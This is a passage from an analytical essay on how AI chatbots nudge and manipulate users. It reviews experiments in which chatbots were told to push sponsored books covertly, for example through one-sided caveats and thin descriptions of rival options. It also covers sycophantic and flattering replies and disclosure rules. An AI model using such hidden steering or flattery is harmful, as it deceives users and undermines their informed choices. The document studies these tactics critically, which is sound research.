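Labels may still have an effect, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, and a 15-point fall would matter a great deal to a shop or a regulator. The two groups also took part at different times, in January and February 2026, though nothing obvious changed in between. It is safer to conclude that more than half of the people who had a warning and a label still chose what the chatbot was promoting, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

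The chatbot may have made the label less effective. In this group, it was instructed to disclose sponsorship and still persuade, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or especially relevant.

Salvi and colleagues also tested how much people valued their choice by offering them a dollar to give up the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books the software had marked, and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the labelled one, so some people in that group learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the label.

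Salvi and colleagues infer from the similar keeping rates that the chatbots had produced real conviction, but the rates may also be similar because people lost very little by being steered. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books of the past two decades, and all five suggestions closely matched what the person had asked for. The software picked the sponsored book at random, so it was on average as good as the other four, and people had little reason to regret choosing it. A patient whom a chatbot steered towards the wrong treatment could lose much more.

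### What the chatbots did to persuade

To find out how the chatbots persuaded, the researchers listed eleven strategies, six that make a book more attractive and five that make it less so. Three language models then marked where each strategy appeared in the 1,207 conversations with persuading chatbots, and a strategy counted only if all three agreed. On a sample of 75 descriptions, the models' markings closely matched those of two human readers, except that agreement was weaker for "understated description", which is harder to judge.

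When the chatbot was told to persuade openly, it used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and hardly ever for the others. It also tied sponsored books to the customer's tastes far more often. It put caveats on unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than on sponsored ones, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. It rarely made outright false claims. Its descriptions of sponsored books were about 67 words longer.

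Strategies that made the unsponsored books look worse best predicted a sponsored choice. People were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about all the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones than when it treated both alike. The difference was about 19 points for thin descriptions and about 12 for linking a book to the customer's tastes. Superlatives did not predict sponsored choices, probably because the chatbot used them almost every time, leaving too few conversations without them for comparison.

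These are associations, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but did not assign the strategies. Each chatbot chose its own strategies in response to what the customer wrote. Suppose a customer says she loves stories about the sea, and the sponsored book happens to be about a shipwreck while the other four are set on farms. The chatbot can easily recommend the shipwreck book and has good reason to add caveats about the others. She would probably have picked the shipwreck book anyway, but her conversation would count as evidence that hedging works. When Salvi and colleagues added language measures such as word count to the same calculation, none of the three strategies remained a reliable predictor on its own, though their estimated effects shrank only modestly. An experiment that varied the caveats and kept everything else fixed would show whether the caveats themselves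 affect what people choose.

If one-sided caveats do persuade, people may miss them because someone looking for a sales pitch would check what the AI says about the sponsored book, not the lukewarm sentences about the others.

The chatbot that hid its persuasion was told to keep its descriptions similar in length to avoid arousing suspicion, and the gap in length fell to 29 words. It almost stopped using thin descriptions as a strategy, with a gap of only 8 points, but the gap in caveats was still 38 points. Fewer people reported bias (14.6%, not statistically distinguishable from the background rate), though those who did still ticked the right books 68% of the time. Hiding the persuasion also made it less effective, with 40.7% of people choosing a sponsored book instead of 61.2%. A company could lower the risk of discovery by hiding its persuasion, and in this experiment it would still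 keep about half of the effect.

### An upper limit, not a measurement

The persuading chatbots are clear examples of non-transparent reflective nudges. Somebody intended to influence the choice, and the customer reasoned from the descriptions. The customer could see the lopsided descriptions in each reply but not the instruction behind them, which was visible only to whoever had written it.

They are not examples of trained behaviour, which the experiment could not have detected because the software chose the sponsored books at random. A model that habitually favours bestsellers will favour them among sponsored and unsponsored books alike, so the habit will cancel out of the comparison.

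The results are better treated as a rough upper limit on how much a model's habit could influence one short, cheap purchase without being noticed. A habit that nobody asked for will usually have a weaker effect than an explicit instruction to steer, and people will probably notice it less often. The limit is rough because the effect could be larger or smaller in other circumstances. Salvi and colleagues expect that an advertiser who matched books to customers would do better than their random choice, and they don't know whether repeated conversations would build trust or suspicion. People also don't scrutinize books averaging $7.40 very closely, and they might read more warily when buying a car or choosing an operation.

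### When the comparison is already on the page

Customers in the book experiment saw only the descriptions that the chatbot gave them, with no others for comparison. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 adults aged 18 to 29, mostly students, who all used chatbots regularly. In each of 11 scenarios, participants read two replies to the same message, one with a manipulative feature and one without. The interviewer then asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

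The researchers built the scenarios from real incidents. In one, a user asks what colour of light will help him sleep. Two replies recommend warm colours, but one explains how to set the lamps he already has, while the other lists two branded lamps with their prices.

| Feature of the manipulative reply | Participants who recognised it |
| --- | --- |
| Sexual role-play with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 |
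| Unrequested product recommendations | 31 of 34 |
| Posing as a licensed counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Padding a simple answer | 19 of 34 |
| Exaggerated flattery | 17 of 34 |
| Drawing on copyrighted text without saying so | 15 of 34 |

The researchers report inconsistent totals. They say participants recognised the manipulative reply in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 (68%). They count 17 recognitions of flattery in one place and 25 in another. When participants saw nothing wrong, the interviewer explained the tactic, so the larger figures may include people who recognised it only after the explanation. The table uses the smaller figures.

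People noticed replies that broke a rule they already held, such as that a chatbot should not claim to be a licensed counsellor. They also noticed one-sided political claims, invented references, unprompted personal questions, and anything that wasted their time. Earlier experience helped, as when one participant recognised the invented references because ChatGPT had given her links that didn't match their content. People who rated their own understanding of AI highly were no better at spotting manipulation in general.

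Participants mostly overlooked nudges that they took for ordinary help. They thought a long answer was thorough and a compliment was polite. Those who wanted a programming bug fixed cared only that the fix was correct. A few trusted the chatbot over their own judgement. In the flattery scenario, where a chatbot guesses that the user has a very high IQ, one participant said she would assume it was right.

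The clearest example is agreement. In an interview, a participant read two replies to a user who said he had stopped taking his medication and felt spiritually awake. She found the first, which congratulated him on his courage, "heart-warming". After reading the second, which urged him to talk to a doctor, she felt that the first had deceived her. She needed the second reply to see what the first had left out, and outside an interview she would have seen only the first.

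Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases where they recognised the tactic. One preferred an inflated guess at her IQ, which she only half believed, to a cautious refusal. Of the 31 people who recognised the product recommendations as a tactic, only one preferred the reply that contained them.

### Nine in ten or one in five?

Nearly all interviewees recognised unrequested product recommendations, but fewer than a quarter of the book buyers reported bias when a chatbot promoted sponsored books to them. This gap is surprisingly large, given that both cases involve a chatbot steering people to a product for commercial reasons.

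Shi and colleagues showed participants the replies side by side, which made manipulation easier to notice. For example, anybody could see that one answer about light included lamps for sale and the other didn't. Asking whether something felt manipulative also prompted participants to look for manipulation. Every pair contained a manipulative reply, and an attentive participant could have worked that out after two or three pairs. The results therefore don't distinguish people who noticed manipulation from people who had learned to expect it in every pair. The experiment also used only one scenario for each tactic, so the difference between flattery and product recommendations may be partly due to the particular conversations.

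But the situations also differed. The man in the lamp scenario asked for information and got a catalogue, while the book buyers had asked for books, so a chatbot's warm recommendation gave them what they had come for. If this difference matters, people will find commercial steering hardest to notice when they have asked for a recommendation, which is also when it is most useful to a seller.

The woman with the knee problem is like the book buyers in this respect. She asked which treatment to choose, so a reply that favours one looks like an answer.

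### Keeping the chatbot's words

Writing assistants influence people differently, because the user adopts the chatbot's words as her own. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. These participants' posts leaned towards that answer, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

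*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that had not been told to take a side, so its results do concern trained behaviour. In the main experiment, 1,501 UK adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals, such as compulsory Covid vaccination, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph. Participants edited this version until it reflected their opinion, then said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use.

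Writers left the chatbot's paragraph untouched 77% of the time, and most of their edits were small. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that a chatbot had been involved. When a chatbot had helped, they rated the writers, on average, as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8 points) and much better informed about the subject. They also thought these writers were better educated and richer. The writers had approved paragraphs that made them seem both clearer and more extreme, but when the researchers asked how they would feel about such changes, most welcomed seeming clearer but not more extreme.

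A follow-up experiment tested whether writers had failed to notice the changes or had noticed and not minded. A new group of 669 writers did the same task, and some had to click through a warning before editing and again before choosing. One version read "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Another described changes that writers welcome, such as clearer writing, and a third covered both kinds. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people probably don't accept the changes out of ignorance.

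That conclusion goes a little too far. In Bovens's terms, the warnings provided type transparency without token transparency. They described what AI tends to do, but the writer still had to judge whether her own paragraph had become more extreme. She could hardly have done so, because the 4.5-point shift is an average over thousands of ratings and would not be visible in a single paragraph. The shift in apparent confidence was larger, but ratings of the unaided paragraphs typically varied by about 24 points, so it too would usually be hidden by ordinary differences between readers and writers.

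Some writers may have been able to see a change. For those whose own paragraphs sounded least confident, the chatbot's help raised apparent confidence by about 18 points. Like Shi and colleagues' participants, they saw both versions, and perhaps they preferred the more confident one.

Another experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports the idea that liking is part of the explanation. They had the software generate several paragraphs and pick the one predicted to best match the strength of the writer's own view. This roughly halved the extra extremity, but the share of writers who preferred the chatbot's paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The less extreme paragraphs also seemed less confident and less clear, qualities that writers value. So a writer can object to sounding extreme and still choose text that makes her sound extreme, without noticing that the extremity comes with the confidence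 and clarity she likes.

The chatbot's paragraph also works as a default, like the message to the surgeon that a patient sends after a glance. Participants had to click past it to finish the task, and leaving it unchanged took the least effort. People might edit more in real life, when their name goes under the text and friends or employers read it.

### Four ways to measure noticing

The studies differ so much in method that their percentages can't go on one scale.

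| Study | What people had in front of them | What they had to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salvi and colleagues | One chatbot's recommendations | Say afterwards whether they had noticed bias, and where | 22% reported bias from a persuading chatbot, 15% when it hid its persuasion |
| Shi and colleagues | A manipulative and a neutral reply | Say while reading whether either felt manipulative | 44% to 91%, depending on the tactic |
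| Röttger and colleagues | Their own paragraph and the chatbot's | Edit the chatbot's until it reflected their view | 23% edited it |

In the experiment on review summaries described earlier, Wang and colleagues instead compared how helpful people said a summary had been with how far it had moved their ratings. This measures whether people know what influenced them, without suggesting the idea through words like "bias" or "manipulative". But it depends on a model of how opinions change, and it can't show whether anybody suspected a motive.

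De Marco and Douglas's three kinds of fact help to explain the differences. The book buyers who ticked the right titles knew an environmental fact, which was that the chatbot had favoured those books. Wang and colleagues tested whether people knew an effect fact, which was how much a summary had changed their minds. Asking whether a reply felt manipulative comes closest to testing for a nudger fact, because people may answer by guessing at the reply's purpose. Edits don't directly show whether people know any of these facts, because a writer may notice a change and approve of it, or correct a sentence without suspecting anything.

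A person can know one of these facts without knowing the others. For example, Kim and colleagues' participants interpreted the hedges correctly, but most guessed wrong about where the hedges came from.

The timing of the question also affects the answers. If people are asked after the choice, they have to rely on memory, and they may reinterpret what they saw because the question suggests there was bias. Asking during the conversation would make them more watchful for the rest of it. Salvi and colleagues' method comes closest to ordinary use, because people in four of their five groups made their choices without being told to be on their guard.

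A stricter experiment would add a chatbot with no instructions to steer and ask its users the same question. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how many people had noticed the steering and how many distrust chatbots in general. The experiment could also ask some people whether the assistant had favoured any of the options and others whether it had been biased. If far more people said yes to "favoured", the low detection rates in the book experiment would partly reflect people noticing the steering but considering it part of an assistant's job.

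## What openness each type calls for, and whether telling people works

In the book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label changed people's choices very little. A seller may still owe customers a label even if it has little effect. Hansen and Jespersen argue that what a choice architect owes people depends on the type of nudge.

### What a choice architect owes

Hansen and Jespersen had governments and employers in mind. The last column of the table applies their recommendations to chatbots.

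| Type of nudge | What Hansen and Jespersen require | What this could mean for a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparent reflective | Responsibility for a mild interruption | It can ask which matters more to the patient, less pain by the spring or avoiding surgery, without further notice |
| Transparent automatic | Passive disclosure and an easy way to complain | The company explains the soothing tone on a help page and reads complaints about it |
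| Non-transparent automatic | Active disclosure, and possibly consent to this kind of nudge in general | The company tells new users that it made the chatbot friendly to win their trust, and asks whether they agree |
| Non-transparent reflective | Consent to each individual nudge, or abstention | The clinics get the woman's agreement before their chatbot slants the risks, or they don't slant them |

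Passive disclosure means being ready to explain and defend the nudge, as Rawls's publicity principle requires, while active disclosure means telling the people affected without being asked.

People can see a transparent automatic nudge but can't easily avoid it, so Hansen and Jespersen hold the choice architect fully responsible for its effects, including side effects. Residents of the Philadelphia street might learn that the bumps are only paint and then drive too fast over a real one, and the road planners would be responsible for that. Caveats on every reply could have a similar side effect if users learned to skip them and missed an important one.

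Their example for non-transparent automatic nudges is an employer who brings in smaller plates. They think she should tell her staff what she has done and why, though they admit this may seem "a bit of overkill". Employees who notice they are snacking between meals could then link this to the plates and raise it with her. Likewise, a user who realised she had stopped checking medical advice could trace this to the chatbot's friendliness if the company had told her about it.

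### Why steering a choice is the strictest case

Non-transparent reflective nudges get the strictest rule because the patient bears responsibility for a decision that somebody else shaped. If a chatbot gave her a slanted account of the risks and the operation goes badly, her family will say she chose it, and she may say so too. Hansen and Jespersen think such nudges can be more invasive than ordinary regulation, because people can see a ban and argue about it.

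This is also why Hansen and Jespersen don't accept general consent for this type. People are usually responsible for particular actions, so agreeing to a kind of influence doesn't cover each decision it leads to. A patient who has accepted terms of use that mention persuasion hasn't agreed to a slanted account of knee surgery. Hansen and Jespersen allow one possible exception, for enforcing important laws whose breach directly harms other people, but it wouldn't cover medical advice about a knee.

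Pajmon and Strle, in *The Transparency of Nudging*, rank the types differently. They consider nudges that work on automatic thinking the worst threat to autonomy and treat reflective nudges as safe. But they describe reflective nudges as transparent, which leaves out slanted accounts of medical risk. Their ranking makes sense for a smaller plate and a fly in a urinal, but it doesn't show that a smaller plate is worse than a misleading description of surgery.

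Hansen and Jespersen argue that abstaining is possible even though any description of an operation has to use some wording. They distinguish wording chosen to push a patient towards one treatment from wording that respects the reasons for leaving the decision to her. Their fairly neutral examples are ballot papers and organ-donor forms. For the knee, an equivalent would be to give the successes and failures of both treatments over the same period.

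### What the companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. In that version, steering includes selective emphasis and omission. Models should also express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, and should not change their position merely to agree with the user.

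Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets similar standards for the company's model, Claude, which should not create false impressions through selective framing, exploit psychological weaknesses or flatter people, and should be open about how confident it is. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This test resembles the publicity principle but applies to a single conversation instead of a policy. Both require only a willingness to disclose, so a user may still not be told about the influence.

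Companies that build products on the models can override some of these rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules of the February 2025 version by who can override them. "Express uncertainty" is at the lowest level, and "Don't be sycophantic" is one level up, alongside users' instructions. Instructions from developers, such as the chain of clinics, rank above both. The clinics could therefore tell their chatbot to sound surer than the evidence warrants, unless that broke a rule OpenAI ranks above developers' instructions.

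Claude's behaviour might also not always match the published constitution, according to Anthropic, which promises to report such gaps, for example in the documents it issues with new models. Anthropic also has some specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution. The text does affect Claude directly, because *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. But nobody can tell from a reply which sentence of the constitution influenced it, or how strongly.

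Changes to a chatbot's manner are public in the same general way. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced several within five weeks. An update in February gave replies a "more measured and grounded" tone and put the most important information first more reliably. One in early March reduced "unnecessary" caveats, and another two weeks later reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A patient who reads these notes knows that caveats have become rarer in general, but not whether the reply she got about physiotherapy would have included one in February.

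All of this is type transparency. Publishing the system prompts would go further. Lawfare contrasts Anthropic, which shares its prompts for Claude, with other labs that keep theirs private. One instruction it quotes is about bullet points and bold text. But the woman would learn nothing from a lab's published prompts about a prompt the clinics had written themselves.

Guidelines are more useful to someone who tests a chatbot. Suppose it supports the woman's plan when she presents it as her own and questions it when she presents it as a stranger's. She can't tell from the test whether anyone wanted this. But OpenAI has said its models shouldn't change their position to please users, so the behaviour is a fault by the company's standard, and she has grounds to complain.

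### What individual consent could look like

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's settings let users choose a style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. A user who turns up the warmth has consented to it much more clearly than one who has only accepted the terms of use. But her consent is less informed than it looks if she doesn't know that, in tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, asking models to be warm tended to lower their accuracy slightly.

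Getting proper consent to a non-transparent nudge, such as a slanted answer, makes it transparent. A chatbot could ask a patient, "Shall I describe both treatments evenly, or make the case for one of them?" If she asks for the case for surgery, she will read the answer as a case for surgery, so the influence is no longer hidden. Hansen and Jespersen's rule therefore comes close to banning non-transparent nudges, with an exception for influence that people have asked for.

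People do ask for nudges. Heidbrink and Klonschinski, in *Nudges, Transparenz und Autonomie*, argue that some nudges are legitimate because they help with a problem the person herself recognises, such as a lack of self-control that conflicts with her long-term preferences. If the woman chooses physiotherapy and asks the chatbot to keep her exercising, it can praise her and remind her how far she has come. She knows the purpose and can tell it to stop. But her request wouldn't permit the chatbot to hide signs that the exercises weren't working.

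Heidbrink and Klonschinski also borrow the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's point that transparency depends on what people can expect from each other. A mother may exaggerate a health risk because she is worried, and her child will probably allow for that, but a patient doesn't expect a doctor to exaggerate. A chatbot that gives medical advice and sells operations could pass for either a doctor or a salesman. If it said at the start of each conversation that it belongs to a company that sells the operation, the woman would know how to read everything after that, though not which sentences to doubt.

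### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation whether or not a company discloses it. Under Article 5, nobody may sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
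3. As a result, somebody takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The harm condition narrows the ban considerably. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, published that month, give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may find quitting unpleasant, but the Commission does not regard that as significant harm. Hansen and Jespersen would object to such hidden influence without consent, even if it improved users' health. The book experiment probably falls outside Article 5 too, though consumer law might still apply. Its chatbots had secret instructions to steer shoppers, but ending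 up with a different $7 novel is unlikely to count as significant harm.

The ban can also cover influence that people notice. The Act's preamble describes techniques that people are aware of but still can't control or resist, so a chatbot that openly pressured a distressed user could break the law. The ban also doesn't require that anyone designed the technique. The Commission's guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. Hansen and Jespersen's definition leaves out such learned behaviour because it requires an attempt to influence.

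A patient whom the clinics' chatbot had talked into an unnecessary operation could plausibly show harm. It would be much harder for her to show that she would otherwise have decided differently, since she never saw an even-handed reply. A regulator could test this by randomly giving people slanted or even-handed versions and comparing their choices, as Salvi and colleagues did with books. The law therefore depends on evidence from many people's choices, whereas Hansen and Jespersen's distinction depends on what one person can see.

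### Do nudges work best in the dark?

Bovens argued that nudges "work best in the dark", which would give anyone who relies on them a reason to resist disclosure. Hansen and Jespersen thought he had overstated the conflict between disclosure and effectiveness. Stickers beside light switches, for example, seem to work because people notice them. They thought disclosure weakens a nudge mainly when it gives people a chance to reflect and they disagree with the nudge's aim.

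Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments that have tested Bovens's claim. In most of them, researchers preselected an option and told some participants that this was meant to influence their choice. Among the default experiments with real stakes, such as a donation or extra survey work, only one found that telling people weakened the default. In that study, telling participants about the default reduced the share who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. A few studies found that at least one wording of the message made the default more effective, and the rest found no reliable difference.

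Other kinds of nudge gave similar results. One experiment listed products in order of carbon footprint, which is close to what a chatbot does when it ranks options. Telling shoppers about the order made no reliable difference.

Two of the exceptions fit Hansen and Jespersen's explanation. When people imagined buying a flat, disclosing a default made them less likely to accept luxury extras but not environmentally friendly ones. In another experiment, a message about what other people did pushed participants towards a riskier lottery, but it had less effect when the researchers disclosed its purpose. Many people might not want luxury extras or extra risk. Two cases picked out after the fact are weak evidence, but they suggest a narrower version of Bovens's claim, that secrecy helps nudges whose aims people don't share.

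Michaelsen concludes that disclosure generally doesn't reduce a nudge's effect, and that in this sense Bovens was wrong. He also thinks the experiments have serious weaknesses.

Many participants didn't take in what the researchers told them. In several studies, about half or fewer correctly answered simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed the preselected option without help. A message pointing it out raised that share by only about 27 percentage points, to almost 60%.

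That would make even a large effect of awareness hard to see. Suppose a default raises the share choosing an option from 40% to 60%, and awareness cancels the whole effect for those 27 people. The overall share would fall by 27% of 20 points, or about 5 points. Researchers would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to detect that reliably, so with a smaller sample they could easily conclude that disclosure makes no difference.

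In many of the experiments, people also had reasons to go along with the nudge once they knew about it. The researcher usually did the nudging, and the most common task was to help her by answering extra questions without pay. Participants in one experiment read that by complying they would "guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Many participants across the experiments were online workers whose pay depended on the researcher's approval. A disclosure can also act as a nudge. When one team tested its disclosure message separately, it changed behaviour at least as much as the default did.

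The choices were mostly low-stakes or hypothetical, and none of the experiments Michaelsen describes involved an adviser presenting the options in conversation. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a patient would resist a chatbot's slanted account of surgery after the chatbot had disclosed the slant.

The experiments give companies a reason to disclose early. In some, telling people about a default in advance did not harm their opinion of whoever had set it, but in two, people thought worse of that person or organisation when they found out afterwards.

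### Acceptable or merely strong

If a nudge works as well after disclosure as before, its defenders will say that people knew about it and were happy to go along. That may be true of someone who already wanted to save more and learns that her employer enrolled her in a pension scheme to raise her savings.

But the nudge may simply be strong, like the boarding music, or people may have taken the disclosure as advice, as De Marco and Douglas suggested for pensions. If people didn't understand the disclosure, the result isn't evidence of what they accept.

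Asking people whether they are satisfied won't separate these explanations, because the book buyers were nearly as attached to a book the chatbot had pushed as to one it hadn't. A better experiment would randomly assign patients to read an even-handed account of the two treatments, a slanted account, or the slanted account with a disclosure. If 40% chose the operation after the even-handed account and 60% after each slanted one, the disclosure would not have reduced the effect of the slant.

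The researchers could then show the third group the even-handed account and let them change their minds without penalty. If nearly all of them still chose the operation, that would be some evidence that they accepted the influence, though people also tend to stick with an earlier choice. If many switched, the nudge had merely been strong. The researchers can't tell which happened from the size of the 20-point gap, so a company can't defend a slanted reply by saying that users kept following it after reading a warning.

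### Explaining a ranking inside the chat

A disclosure helps most if it describes the reply the user is reading. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, studied a laptop adviser designed to give such disclosures. The program turns a user's description of her needs into requirements such as price, storage and screen size. A fixed formula then scores the laptops, and a language model writes the descriptions using only facts from the catalogue. The adviser shows nine laptops above a button marked "Why this ranking?", which opens a chart and a written account of how well up to three selected laptops match the requirements. A further click shows the exact penalties the formula gave each one.

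The explanation can be accurate because the ranking comes from the formula. An ordinary chatbot that puts an operation first has no formula that it can show. If the woman asks why it put the operation first, the model generates more text, which may give a plausible reason rather than the actual cause.

Seven people in the UK each did three search tasks with the adviser while thinking aloud, with a limit of about seven minutes per task. They found the tasks easy and were satisfied with the adviser, and several liked the idea of the ranking explanation. But the explanation caused the most severe problem in the study, and four of the seven had trouble interpreting it. One asked why the price penalty was 34%, and another thought the word "penalty" sounded negative. The adviser had also inferred requirements that people hadn't stated, so one participant was confused to see a laptop penalized for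 its storage, which they had never mentioned.

Two people weren't sure the laptop on the left was the best match. The program could show the exact penalties behind its ranking, but it hadn't made clear to them which laptop it ranked first.

Schott and colleagues suggest showing how well each laptop matches instead of how heavily the formula penalises it, and asking users to confirm inferred requirements. Pajmon and Strle favour the related "nudge plus", which builds a prompt to reflect into the nudge itself. The study by Schott and colleagues provides no evidence for either proposal because it had no comparison group. Its seven participants are enough to identify problems but too few to estimate how common they are. The tasks also directed participants to the explanation, so the study doesn't show how many people would open it unprompted. Two participants wondered whether a commercial version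 would steer them towards more expensive laptops. A list of penalties wouldn't necessarily answer that question, because the company could choose the formula to increase its profits.

Knee treatments don't come with a table of specifications, but a reply could still be open about its order, its gaps and its owner in plain words. This one is invented, like the original:

> I've listed the treatments in the order you mentioned them. Of 100 people who have the operation, about 80 have less pain a year later and 20 don't. I don't have a comparable figure for physiotherapy, but you could ask your surgeon for one. This chatbot belongs to a chain of clinics that sells the operation.

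The woman learns about the failures as well as the successes, which figure is missing, and who might profit from her decision, without having to open anything or interpret a score. She still has to trust what the chatbot says about the order of the treatments, but she can check it by asking again with the treatments reversed.
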